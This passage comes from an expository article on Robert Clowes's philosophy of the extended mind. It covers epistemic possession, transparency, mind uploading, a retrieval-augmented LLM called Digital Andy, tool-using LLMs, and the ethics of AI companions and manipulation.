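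He therefore adds his own condition, epistemic possession, which requires that the person be able, at least to a small degree, to inspect the resource, guard it against unwanted changes and revise it. The results then differ for different parts of Marta's phone.

| Condition | Proposed by | Marta's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Constancy: she has it with her and regularly consults it | Clark and Chalmers | Yes |
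| Facility: she can easily use what it contains | Clark and Chalmers | Yes |
| Trust: she accepts what she finds there | Clark and Chalmers | Usually |
| Prior endorsement: she accepted the contents earlier | Clark and Chalmers | Photographs she chose to keep, but not strangers' edits to the map |
| Personalisation and entrenchment: she and the tool have adapted to each other | Sterelny | Yes for her albums and saved routes, partly for the map |
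| Epistemic possession: she can inspect, guard and revise it | Clowes | Only the parts she manages herself |

An album that Marta arranges and captions could qualify, but a slideshow that the company's software puts together probably could not. Clowes similarly treats Google Search only as support for the mind, however much a person relies on it. He thinks Bell and Jones meet all the conditions. Bell knows how his system works because he and his team built it. Jones can check why he is doing something. When the psychologist Gary Marcus emailed him, Jones had no idea who Marcus was, so he searched for the name and found his own note on how they had come to be in touch. Clowes concedes that his account of Jones, which comes from a blog and interviews, is "something less than the gold standard" of scientific evidence.

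The new condition fits awkwardly with the parity principle, because much of the brain would fail it. Marta cannot inspect the processes by which she recognises a face, yet nobody concludes that they are not hers. Clowes answers that possession need only be partial, but admits that it is hard to say how much is enough. His examples suggest that control matters more than inspection. If so, Marta's visual system can count as hers because no company can rewrite it overnight.

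Another objection concerns speed. A memory in the brain can combine with almost anything else a person believes, whereas a stored photograph has to be looked at again before it can affect other thoughts. Clowes suggests allowing longer timescales, since a device may shape someone's thinking over months or years. But that would also let in many other influences, such as teachers and favourite newspapers, so excluding them would depend mostly on the other conditions.

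### Against the "impact" of the internet

Most online services fail the stricter test, but they may still change how people think. According to the PhilPeople abstract of Clowes, Smart and Heersmink's *Minds Online* (2017), researchers had concentrated on the web's social, political and economic effects, and needed to study its effects on thought and knowledge too. In their chapter on the internet's cognitive ecology, the three consider embodied, embedded, distributed and collective thinking alongside the extended mind. Even if the online map is not part of Marta's mind, her reliance on it is embedded cognition, and the strangers who correct it are thinking collectively.

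In *Immaterial engagement*, Clowes (2018) argues against the idea that the internet acts on human minds from outside and people passively undergo its effects, which he calls the impact thesis. He notes that one influential review of the internet and cognition uses the word "impact" at least 18 times. His alternative comes from the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris, whose material engagement theory holds that many human abilities develop through handling things. A potter, for example, learns how hard to press by feeling the wet clay. Malafouris argues that people in the ancient Near East developed mathematics from a basic sense of number partly by using clay tokens. If he is right, technology helps form the mind rather than acting on one that is already complete.

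Finding the way with a phone also takes some skill. When the map doesn't show clearly where Marta is, she walks a little way up the street to see which way the dot moves. Like the Tetris player who rotates a block on the screen, she acts to find something out. On streets she knows, she may ignore the phone's directions, so her route depends partly on her own choices.

Clowes also questions the evidence that the internet damages attention. In 2009 Eyal Ophir and colleagues found that people who often used several media at once were worse at ignoring distractions. A later study linked this habit to less grey matter in a brain region involved in control. But these are correlations, and easily distracted people may be drawn to using several media at once. Some later experiments also failed to find the attention deficit. Clowes is also cautious about a well-known 2011 study by Betsy Sparrow and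 colleagues, in which people remembered facts less well if they expected a computer to keep them. He cites Heersmink's complaint that the computers in the study were not online.

Clowes goes further and argues that some software strengthens self-control. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that human agents make plans, hold themselves to those plans, and think of themselves as lasting through time. Clowes sets a daily limit on distracting websites, and a browser extension called StayFocusd blocks them when his time runs out. As in his model of inner speech, a person steers their own behaviour with a message they have arranged to receive. Who sets the rule matters, because a parental-control app can work in much the same way but enforces the parent's policy.

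StayFocusd shows how software could support self-control, but Clowes offers only his own experience as evidence that it does. Rejecting the impact thesis also does not settle whether heavy internet use harms attention. People choose to smoke and become skilled at it, and smoking still damages their lungs. Clowes's argument is strongest against the assumption that such harm is inevitable, since people can change both the devices and their habits.

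The comparison with the potter also has a limit. A potter can feel the clay push back, but Marta can't feel the company's ranking rules or the profile it has built of her. Clowes calls this side of the internet "immaterial" and accepts that hidden workings can weaken a person's agency. In *The Internet Extended Person*, Clowes (2020) extends the concern to people's sense of who they are, and asks in the subtitle whether the result is an "exoself" or a "doppelganger". For Marta, the question is roughly whether her online record is an outer part of her or a likeness that someone else maintains.

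### Seeing through a tool and seeing into it

A practised user of a map app thinks about the streets and stops noticing the app. Philosophers call this phenomenal transparency, and Wheeler traces the idea to Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty in *The reappearing tool* (2019). Some supporters of the extended mind made transparency a requirement, arguing that a tool remains an object in the world, rather than part of the mind, until its user stops noticing it.

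Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, conclude that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be part of someone's thinking. A person walking may not notice the pavement, for example, but it isn't part of their mind.

The other half of the claim is more controversial. In an earlier paper, Andrada argued that extended thinking can include conscious attention, which need not be effortful, and that people experience their bodies and devices in very different ways. Another argument appeals to parity. Someone who recites a rhyme to work out how many days April has attends to the rhyme, yet it comes from their own memory. If an inner resource can be noticed and still belong to the mind, so can an outer one. A defender may reply that the same object can be transparent in one respect and not in another, as when Marta studies a photograph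 and ignores the screen it is on. This reply preserves the requirement but makes it so easy to meet that it no longer excludes much.

Smart and colleagues also deny that experience can settle whether a tool is part of a thinking process or merely one of its causes. Coffee may help someone think, but it isn't part of their thinking, however it feels to them. They still see transparency as somewhat relevant. One plausible reason is that people use fluent tools more often, which gives those tools more chances to become part of their thinking.

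This changes Clowes's earlier position but leaves his six conditions intact. In 2013 he thought that transparency might turn out to be centrally important, and in 2014 he said that it made a technology ripe for deep incorporation, but he never made it one of the six. The later paper also removes a worry he raised in 2014, that a map which announced every change would be less transparent and so less fit to be part of Otto's mind. If transparency isn't required, the announcements count in the map's favour, because they give Otto more control. However, the later paper weakens his use of Jones, whose feeling that the software is part of his mind can no longer count for much. Clowes has to rely instead on what Jones can do with the software.

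In debates about AI, "transparency" means almost the opposite, since people who demand it want to know how a system works. In *Varieties of transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish seeing through a device from seeing into it. When Marta types "café" and the right picture appears, she sees through the search software to her evening out, but she can't see into it to learn why it returned that picture and left out others. Designing for one kind of transparency can work against the other, because a smooth interface hides its workings. Clowes had already offered a partial solution in his 2014 paper, where he suggested that a tool need only be open to inspection when its user wants to inspect it.

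White, Clark and colleagues (2025) discuss newer systems in which homes and classrooms are full of networked devices that learn about people in the background, without an interface or any deliberate action by the user. They find that trust and transparency are poor tests for such places. Epistemic possession would at least be a clear test, which these systems would fail because people can hardly inspect or revise a system they don't know they are using.

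### Is the mind flat?

The argument about Otto assumes that Inga already believes the museum is on 53rd Street before she thinks about it. The psychologist Nick Chater disputes this kind of assumption in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that the brain makes up beliefs and motives as it goes along and has no hidden store of them, although people imagine that they have one and sometimes look inside to report on it.

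One of Chater's examples is an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it. They could not have been reporting their reason for choosing it, because they hadn't chosen it.

Andrada and Clowes answer Chater in "Situating Mental Depth" (2022). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they accept that Chater is partly right but deny that this amounts to a case against mental depth as such. They use cognitive science to build a new account of depth, and the title suggests that depth lies partly in a person's situation. On that reading, depth builds up over time and partly outside the head. Suppose someone asks Marta why she likes the café, and she invents a reason on the spot.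 Her photographs and routes may still show that she has gone there every Friday for a year, always with the same friend, and she can look at them and give a better answer.

This kind of reply counts against the inference from "people make up explanations" to "there is nothing beneath the explanations". It doesn't restore the ready-made motives that Chater denies. Chater accepts that the brain keeps traces of earlier thoughts and builds new ones from them. He could accept everything in Marta's records and still insist that a year of Fridays is a habit, not a hidden reason. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as "depth".

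Chater's argument is also awkward for the extended mind thesis. If Inga has no stored belief about the museum, Otto's notebook can't contain the equivalent of one. The two would still be on a par, but only because neither believes anything about 53rd Street until they need to find the museum.

### The mind-technology problem

Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito group these questions together in their 2021 book *The Mind-Technology Problem*, which followed a 2016 conference in Lisbon. They present the mind-technology problem as the successor to the mind-body problem, which René Descartes put in its modern form in the seventeenth century. Descartes explained bodies as machines but held that the mind was a different kind of substance. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how a purely thinking thing could move a body, and his answers did not satisfy her.

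According to the three editors, few philosophers now accept substance dualism, mainly because of progress in science and technology. Computers made it easier to imagine a mechanism that reasons, but they also raised new problems about where a mind ends and whether it could run on something other than a brain. The editors call these problems a constellation because each looks different when the background assumptions change.

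"Successor" is probably too strong a word. The computer gave philosophers a model of reasoning but did not explain why seeing red feels like anything, so that part of the old problem remains. The editors themselves say the mind-body problem is far from solved. Their claim is more convincing as a historical one, that technology changed which questions about the mind seem urgent.

Mind uploading brings the old and new questions together. In "Slow Continuous Mind Uploading", a chapter of the book, Clowes and Gärtner start from the idea that the mind is software running on the brain. People who accept this idea usually imagine a machine copying the brain into a computer and destroying the original, either all at once or piece by piece. An obvious objection to copying everything at once is that if the machine left the brain intact, there would be two people, and the original person would have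 no reason to think they had moved into the computer.

The slow, continuous uploading in the chapter's title has no single moment of transfer. The idea of the extended mind suggests how it might begin. Suppose that over fifty years Marta's phone and its successors come to handle her routes, then her appointments, then much of her personal past. If each device becomes part of her mind, her mind gradually consists more of technology and less of brain, while she goes on living her life.

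This is a more natural story than the others, but it's doubtful that Marta could survive the death of her brain this way. On Clowes's conditions, her records belong to her mind because she consults, trusts and revises them. When she dies, nobody is left to do that. The technology would have to take over the consulting and revising as well as the storage, and then it would need to be a mind itself. Whether a computer can be a mind is the question that uploading started from, and in the same book Gualtiero Piccinini calls mind uploading a myth. A company would also probably own the servers, so Marta's existence would depend on a system that she may not be able to inspect or guard. Clowes had excluded such systems from the mind in 2014.

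## Large language models as tools for thought and as companions

Philosophers debating the extended mind usually ask whether a device can be part of a person's mind. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether an AI system can be extended in the same way. Their test case is Digital Andy, an LLM that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using passages from Clark's writings.

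Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues had already made an LLM of another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, by training GPT-3 further on his works. This process, called fine-tuning, changed the model's internal parameters. Digital Andy instead uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages in an outside store and adds them to the prompt without changing the model.

### How Digital Andy answers a question

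Smart collected 58 of Clark's publications: 7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited works. Without notes, figures and reference lists, they came to 979,769 words. He divided the text into 7,931 chunks by paragraph and, separately, into 1,086 chunks by section. An embedding model then turned each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers, which work like coordinates in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

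When a user asks a question, such as one about Clark's cat, Lolo, the Digital Andy app sends it to the same embedding model and gets back another 1,536 numbers. The system measures the distance between the question and each chunk by adding up the squared differences between their matching numbers. It then returns the 20 nearest paragraphs or the 5 nearest sections, depending on a setting. The app combines these passages, an instruction to use them and the user's question into a prompt. It sends this to the LLM with a separate instruction to impersonate Clark, and displays the answer.

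With the paragraph setting, the nearest chunk came from a 2003 book in which Clark mentions his cat, Lolo, and the model could answer the question. None of the passages mentioned Lolo with the section setting, and the model failed to recognise that Clark had a cat. An average section has 1,146 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) and an average paragraph has 156, so a passing remark about a cat has little effect on the numbers that represent a whole section. Simply giving the model more text would not fix this, because the section setting probably supplied more text than the paragraph setting did. Five average sections contain about 5,700 tokens, and twenty average paragraphs contain about 3,100.

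On 26 December 2023, Smart and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 twenty questions about Clark's work under four conditions. The question about the cat was extra.

| Condition | Passages in the prompt | Instruction to the model | "What is wideware?" | "Who is Otto?" | Clark's cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 20 | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Correct | Knew of Lolo |
| Sections | 5 | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Correct | Did not know |
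| Modified GPT | None | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Correct | Did not know |
| Default GPT | None | Be a helpful assistant | Did not know the word | Gave the origin of the name | Did not know |

"Wideware" is Clark's word for machinery of thought outside the brain. Across the 20 questions, Smart and colleagues thought the two conditions with retrieval gave the best answers and were about equally good. Their judgement was informal and based on one response to each question, and Clowes, a co-author, did the testing. They report no blind ratings by other readers. The test shows that retrieval can supply facts the model lacks, but it does not show how closely Digital Andy resembles Clark.

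The philosophical question is how the model and the store are connected, which does not depend on how good the model is. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-3.5, and a newer model might know more about Clark without any help, but the same store works with newer models too.

### Is Digital Andy an extended system?

Like Otto, Digital Andy relies on information outside the neural network that uses it. For readers who deny that an LLM thinks at all, Smart and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the external store is part of the computational machinery that produces the answers.

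One reason to doubt that it is part of the machinery is what Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem. Otto needs his notebook because he can't remember the address, but GPT-3.5 evidently had a good deal of Clark's work in its internal memory, since it could explain Otto and wideware without retrieval when prompted to impersonate Clark. To test whether this matters, they imagine that Inga also has a notebook and looks up the museum's address there, although she could have recalled it. Her notebook then guides her just as Otto's guides him. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper even if they could have done it in their head.

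This reply works only if the model used the passages rather than answering from memory. Smart and colleagues point out that a few answers referred to the retrieved information, although the prompt included an instruction not to mention it. Retrieval also changed what the model wrote about the Dark Room Problem, the question of why people don't shut themselves in a dark room if their brains work to avoid surprise. Clark connects the problem with predictive processing, and the model did so when given passages from the section store but not when given none. The example of Lolo the cat is better evidence, because the model had no information about Lolo until it received a paragraph that mentioned the cat.

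Redundancy also arises only because the chosen philosopher is famous, and would not arise if the store held unpublished work. The negative verdict on Digital Andy therefore depends on the other difficulty, the agency problem. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to see an exhibition, whereas Digital Andy's LLM never requests anything. The app receives the question, searches the store, writes the prompt and collects the answer. Since the app calls the LLM, one could just as well say that the LLM is part of the app's extended machinery.

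Smart and colleagues put a version of this problem to Digital Andy, which answered that Otto's mind could still be extended if someone called George looked things up for him. They accept that this might be right if George were responding to Otto's requests or anticipating his needs, but the app does neither for the LLM.

This verdict is Smart's and shouldn't be attributed to Clowes. According to a footnote, the co-authors disagree about how much the agency problem matters, and the paper gives the view of Smart, its lead author. One reason to disagree with him is that people often remember things without trying to. A smell can remind Inga of her school, and the memory is still hers. If so, a memory can be someone's own even if they didn't start the retrieval, although starting it may matter more when the information is stored outside the body.

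The verdict also depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. Smart and colleagues first use the name for the LLM together with the retrieved information, but in discussing agency they use it for the LLM alone. If the name also covered the app and the database, the system would start its own searches. But the database would then be an ordinary part of the system, not something outside it that the system could extend into.

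### Models that use outside tools

In a variant called active RAG, the model can start the search. It drafts an answer, and the probabilities it gives to its own words serve as a measure of confidence. If confidence is low, the model searches and uses the results. Smart and colleagues think this deals with both problems, since the model controls the search and searches only when its internal memory is likely to fall short. They add that newer LLMs can search the web or call other software without explicit instructions. Their argument against Digital Andy therefore doesn't apply to many of the systems people now use.

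"The Gift of Language" argues that some LLMs are extended cognitive or computational systems, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, which lists the chapter under both Clowes and Smart. The main examples are LLMs that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and online tools. This fits the verdict on Digital Andy if these LLMs start their own searches. PhilPeople dates the chapter to 2025, but Ethics Press planned to release the book it belongs to, *Advances in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2026.

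In *Building AGI One Word at a Time* (2026), Smart and Clowes apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that can do a wide variety of cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical human. They propose that a system could be general by being good at one thing, building mechanisms that include outside resources. People often imagine AGI instead as one very large artificial brain.

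Smart and Clowes give the example of counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". This has been hard for LLMs, partly because they process text in chunks that are usually longer than one letter. But an LLM can write a short program that counts the letters, have a code interpreter run it, and read the result. Similarly, a model that can't interpret images can send a picture to a vision system and use the description it returns. Smart and Clowes conclude that an LLM that can use a programming language well enough can in principle do anything an ordinary computer can. In practice, most of the work in solving a hard problem is finding the right program, and the interpreter doesn't help with that.

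Smart and Clowes also count step-by-step reasoning as extended. When a model writes out intermediate steps, each step becomes part of its input for the next, and the model solves hard problems more often than when it has to answer at once. The self-cueing agents of 2005 also received their own words as input. Smart and Clowes compare the LLM's process to a person thinking on paper. But the model's notes never leave the computer, so one could also compare them to inner speech, in which case the steps would be part of the model's own thinking and nothing would be extended. The philosopher Cameron Buckner instead suggests that an LLM could play some of the roles of inner speech within a larger artificial mind.

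The agency problem also arises here, because an LLM can write a search command but depends on other software to carry it out, much as Otto depends on his hands to open the notebook. The problem seems less serious than in Digital Andy's case, because the LLM's output determines whether the search happens and what it is for.

Smart and Clowes do not treat the growth of LLMs as evidence against their view, because a larger model may also be better at using what is around it. GPT-3 reportedly had 175 billion parameters and GPT-4 an estimated 1.75 trillion, which looks like progress through bigger artificial brains. Their reply is reasonable, but if both explanations are possible, better performance from larger models can't by itself show which is right. A fairer test would compare how much each model gains from tools with how much it improves without them.

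### What generative AI means for 4E cognitive science

LLMs are awkward for the 4E tradition in which Clowes works. In an undated seminar at the University of Lisbon, *Deep learning, deep minds and 4E Cognitive Science*, he raised the possibility that systems like ChatGPT are examples of "0E cognition". The robots that Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s and 1990s fitted 4E ideas well because they coped with the world by responding to it directly. ChatGPT owes more to connectionism, the older programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. According to the seminar abstract from CFCUL, the university's centre for the philosophy of science, the makers of such systems also describe them in terms of representations. Their success without a body, and apparently with plenty of representations, might therefore severely challenge the radical wing of the 4E movement.

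Radical enactivists can reply that their claim is about how living creatures think, so a machine that produces similar results in another way doesn't refute it, just as an aeroplane doesn't refute a theory of how birds fly. LLMs are a greater challenge to anyone who held that intelligent language use is impossible without a body. An LLM that uses tools also seems to have at least one of the four Es. By the Porto workshop on 5 September 2025, Clowes was referring in his title to the "extended mechanisms" of generative AI, though he still called them a challenge to 4E cognitive science, according to the programme from Instituto de Filosofia da Universidade do Porto.

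The Es may also describe the relation between a person and an LLM better than they describe the LLM alone. Someone who plans a trip with a chatbot brings a body, a purpose and knowledge of the world to the conversation, and the chatbot's suggestions change what the person thinks of next. This view avoids the question of whether the machine has a mind, but it leaves open whose thinking it is.

In *Generative midtended cognition* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo argue that generative AI can become involved in forming a person's intentions, and that theories of the extended mind do not capture this. The abstract of Barandiaran's University of Sussex talk in April, *Transforming agency through generative midtended cognition*, places "midtended" processes between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and processes that extend beyond the person.

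For example, someone writing a report types "The main problem with the plan is", and the software suggests "that nobody has agreed to pay for it". The writer had not thought of this but accepts it and builds the next paragraph on it. Otto's notebook, by contrast, gives him back something he had already decided to believe. The suggestion would fit Clark and Chalmers's original conditions poorly, since the writer had not accepted it before the software offered it. Yet it is more than a handy tool, because it seems to have influenced what the writer meant to say.

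It is less clear that this needs a new category. People finish each other's sentences, and ideas often come to them unplanned, so they have never fully directed their own intentions. The difference may be that this now happens more often and that a company's software does it. Clowes's condition of epistemic possession could still be useful, because a writer who checks and rewrites the suggestions has a better claim to the result than one who accepts them all.

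### Privacy, manipulation and agency

If outside resources can be part of a mind, interfering with them may be more serious than it looks. In a 2024 chapter, "The ethics of the extended mind", Clowes, Smart and their co-author discuss mental privacy, mental manipulation and agency. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they also consider the subject using general ethical theories, including consequentialism, which judges actions by their results.

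If the album Marta arranged on her phone is part of her mind, someone who copies it without permission has in a sense read her memory, and the law might have to treat a search of her phone more like a search of her thoughts. One could object that diaries already deserve strong protection, although few people think a diary is part of its owner's mind. The extended mind thesis gives a further reason to protect Marta's phone, but the case for privacy doesn't depend on it.

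By the conditions Clowes set in 2014, the parts of the phone that a company can most easily manipulate are not part of Marta's mind, because she can't inspect or guard them. If the company secretly changed what they show her, it would therefore be deceiving her, not tampering with her mind. An ethics of the extended mind would protect her own album well but barely cover the company's slideshow. To cover both, it needs a principle about influencing minds as well as one about intruding into them.

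Ryan Timms and David Spurrett's idea of "hostile scaffolding" comes closer to such a principle. It applies to surroundings that shape people's thinking in ways that serve someone else's interests at the expense of their own, such as a casino designed to keep gamblers playing. It applies whether or not the casino is part of anyone's mind. Clowes debated algorithms, AI and hostile scaffolding with Spurrett at IFILNOVA's *GENAI Project Launch Meeting* (undated), and the idea also featured in the announcement of their workshop on cognitive ecologies and disruptive technologies.

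Clowes's publications on PhilPeople also include the introduction to a 2026 special issue of *Social Epistemology*, "The Mind-Technology Problem in the Age of GenAI". The introduction opens with the spread of AI and "smart" devices through everyday life. In "Building Extended Minds", forthcoming in the same journal, Smart takes an engineering approach to the mind-technology problem, asking what it would take to build an extended mind.

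### Artificial friends and human flourishing

Unlike a notebook, an LLM can also seem like another person, which was a major theme of Clowes's GENAI project. IFILNOVA's *GENAI* gives the project's aim as exploring and safeguarding the conditions for people's minds to develop well as generative AI spreads. The project set out to examine whether ideas such as cognition, creativity and agency need revising, and to develop resources to help people adapt.

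The programme for a public meeting held in Lisbon on 8 and 9 July 2024, IFILNOVA's *GENAI 2024* (2024), lists a talk by Clowes called "Enhanced Confabulation, Ersatz Others and Being Someone". He also gave a short session on interpreting texts with Digital Andy, which the programme lists as his co-speaker. Other speakers doubted that LLMs have much of a mind. Keith Frankish's talk was called "LLMs Are Just Playing Games With Us", and Jeremy Pober and Schwitzgebel's title referred to a "mimicry argument" against robot consciousness.

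Clowes returned to artificial companions in his talk "Ersatz Others and their Solicitations: Large Language Models as Friends and Significant Others", given at an undated IFILNOVA workshop, *Large Language Models, Artificial Others and Cognitive Flourishing*. The organisers, who included Clowes, asked how people might live with LLMs that they treat as persons in intimate settings, and whether this is changing people's sense of what another mind is. "Ersatz" describes a substitute, usually an inferior one, so the title suggests that Clowes doesn't regard LLMs as real friends or partners.

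Clowes's talk at the workshop on disruptive technologies was about bringing generative AI into people's lives "as Extended Minds and Virtual Personalities", a phrase from its title. According to IFILNOVA, he gave the talk on 8 November, but the programme omits the year. If a chatbot is part of a user's mind, confiding in it is a way of talking to oneself, and its agreement should give the user little extra confidence. But a user may reasonably want a companion to disagree sometimes. A chatbot that remembers everything users tell it and always takes their side could feel like a friend while mostly repeating their own opinions.

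Epistemic possession also applies poorly to companions. Marta should be able to inspect and revise her own memory, but someone whose opinions she could edit would hardly be a friend. The company that runs the chatbot, however, can edit its opinions and may change its personality overnight. A good test for a companion would therefore have to cover who controls it and whether it serves Marta's interests, as well as how well it fits into her thinking.

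Clowes's keynote at the May 2026 conference on artificial creativity is about the more general danger of relying too much on AI. In the abstract, published by CFUL, he describes creative work as a cycle in which users write a prompt, judge the result and try again, and their intentions change along the way. Users who leave everything to the system risk what he calls "dead roads", on which they lose skills and explore less. He thinks people can flourish alongside generative AI if they keep practising their skills, keep ownership of the work and can reflect on what the tools are doing.

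These conditions are plausible but hard to apply. People can do without some skills, but a student who never learns to build an argument may be unable to tell whether an AI's argument is good. To make his proposal useful, Clowes would need to specify which skills people should keep and how much practice that takes.
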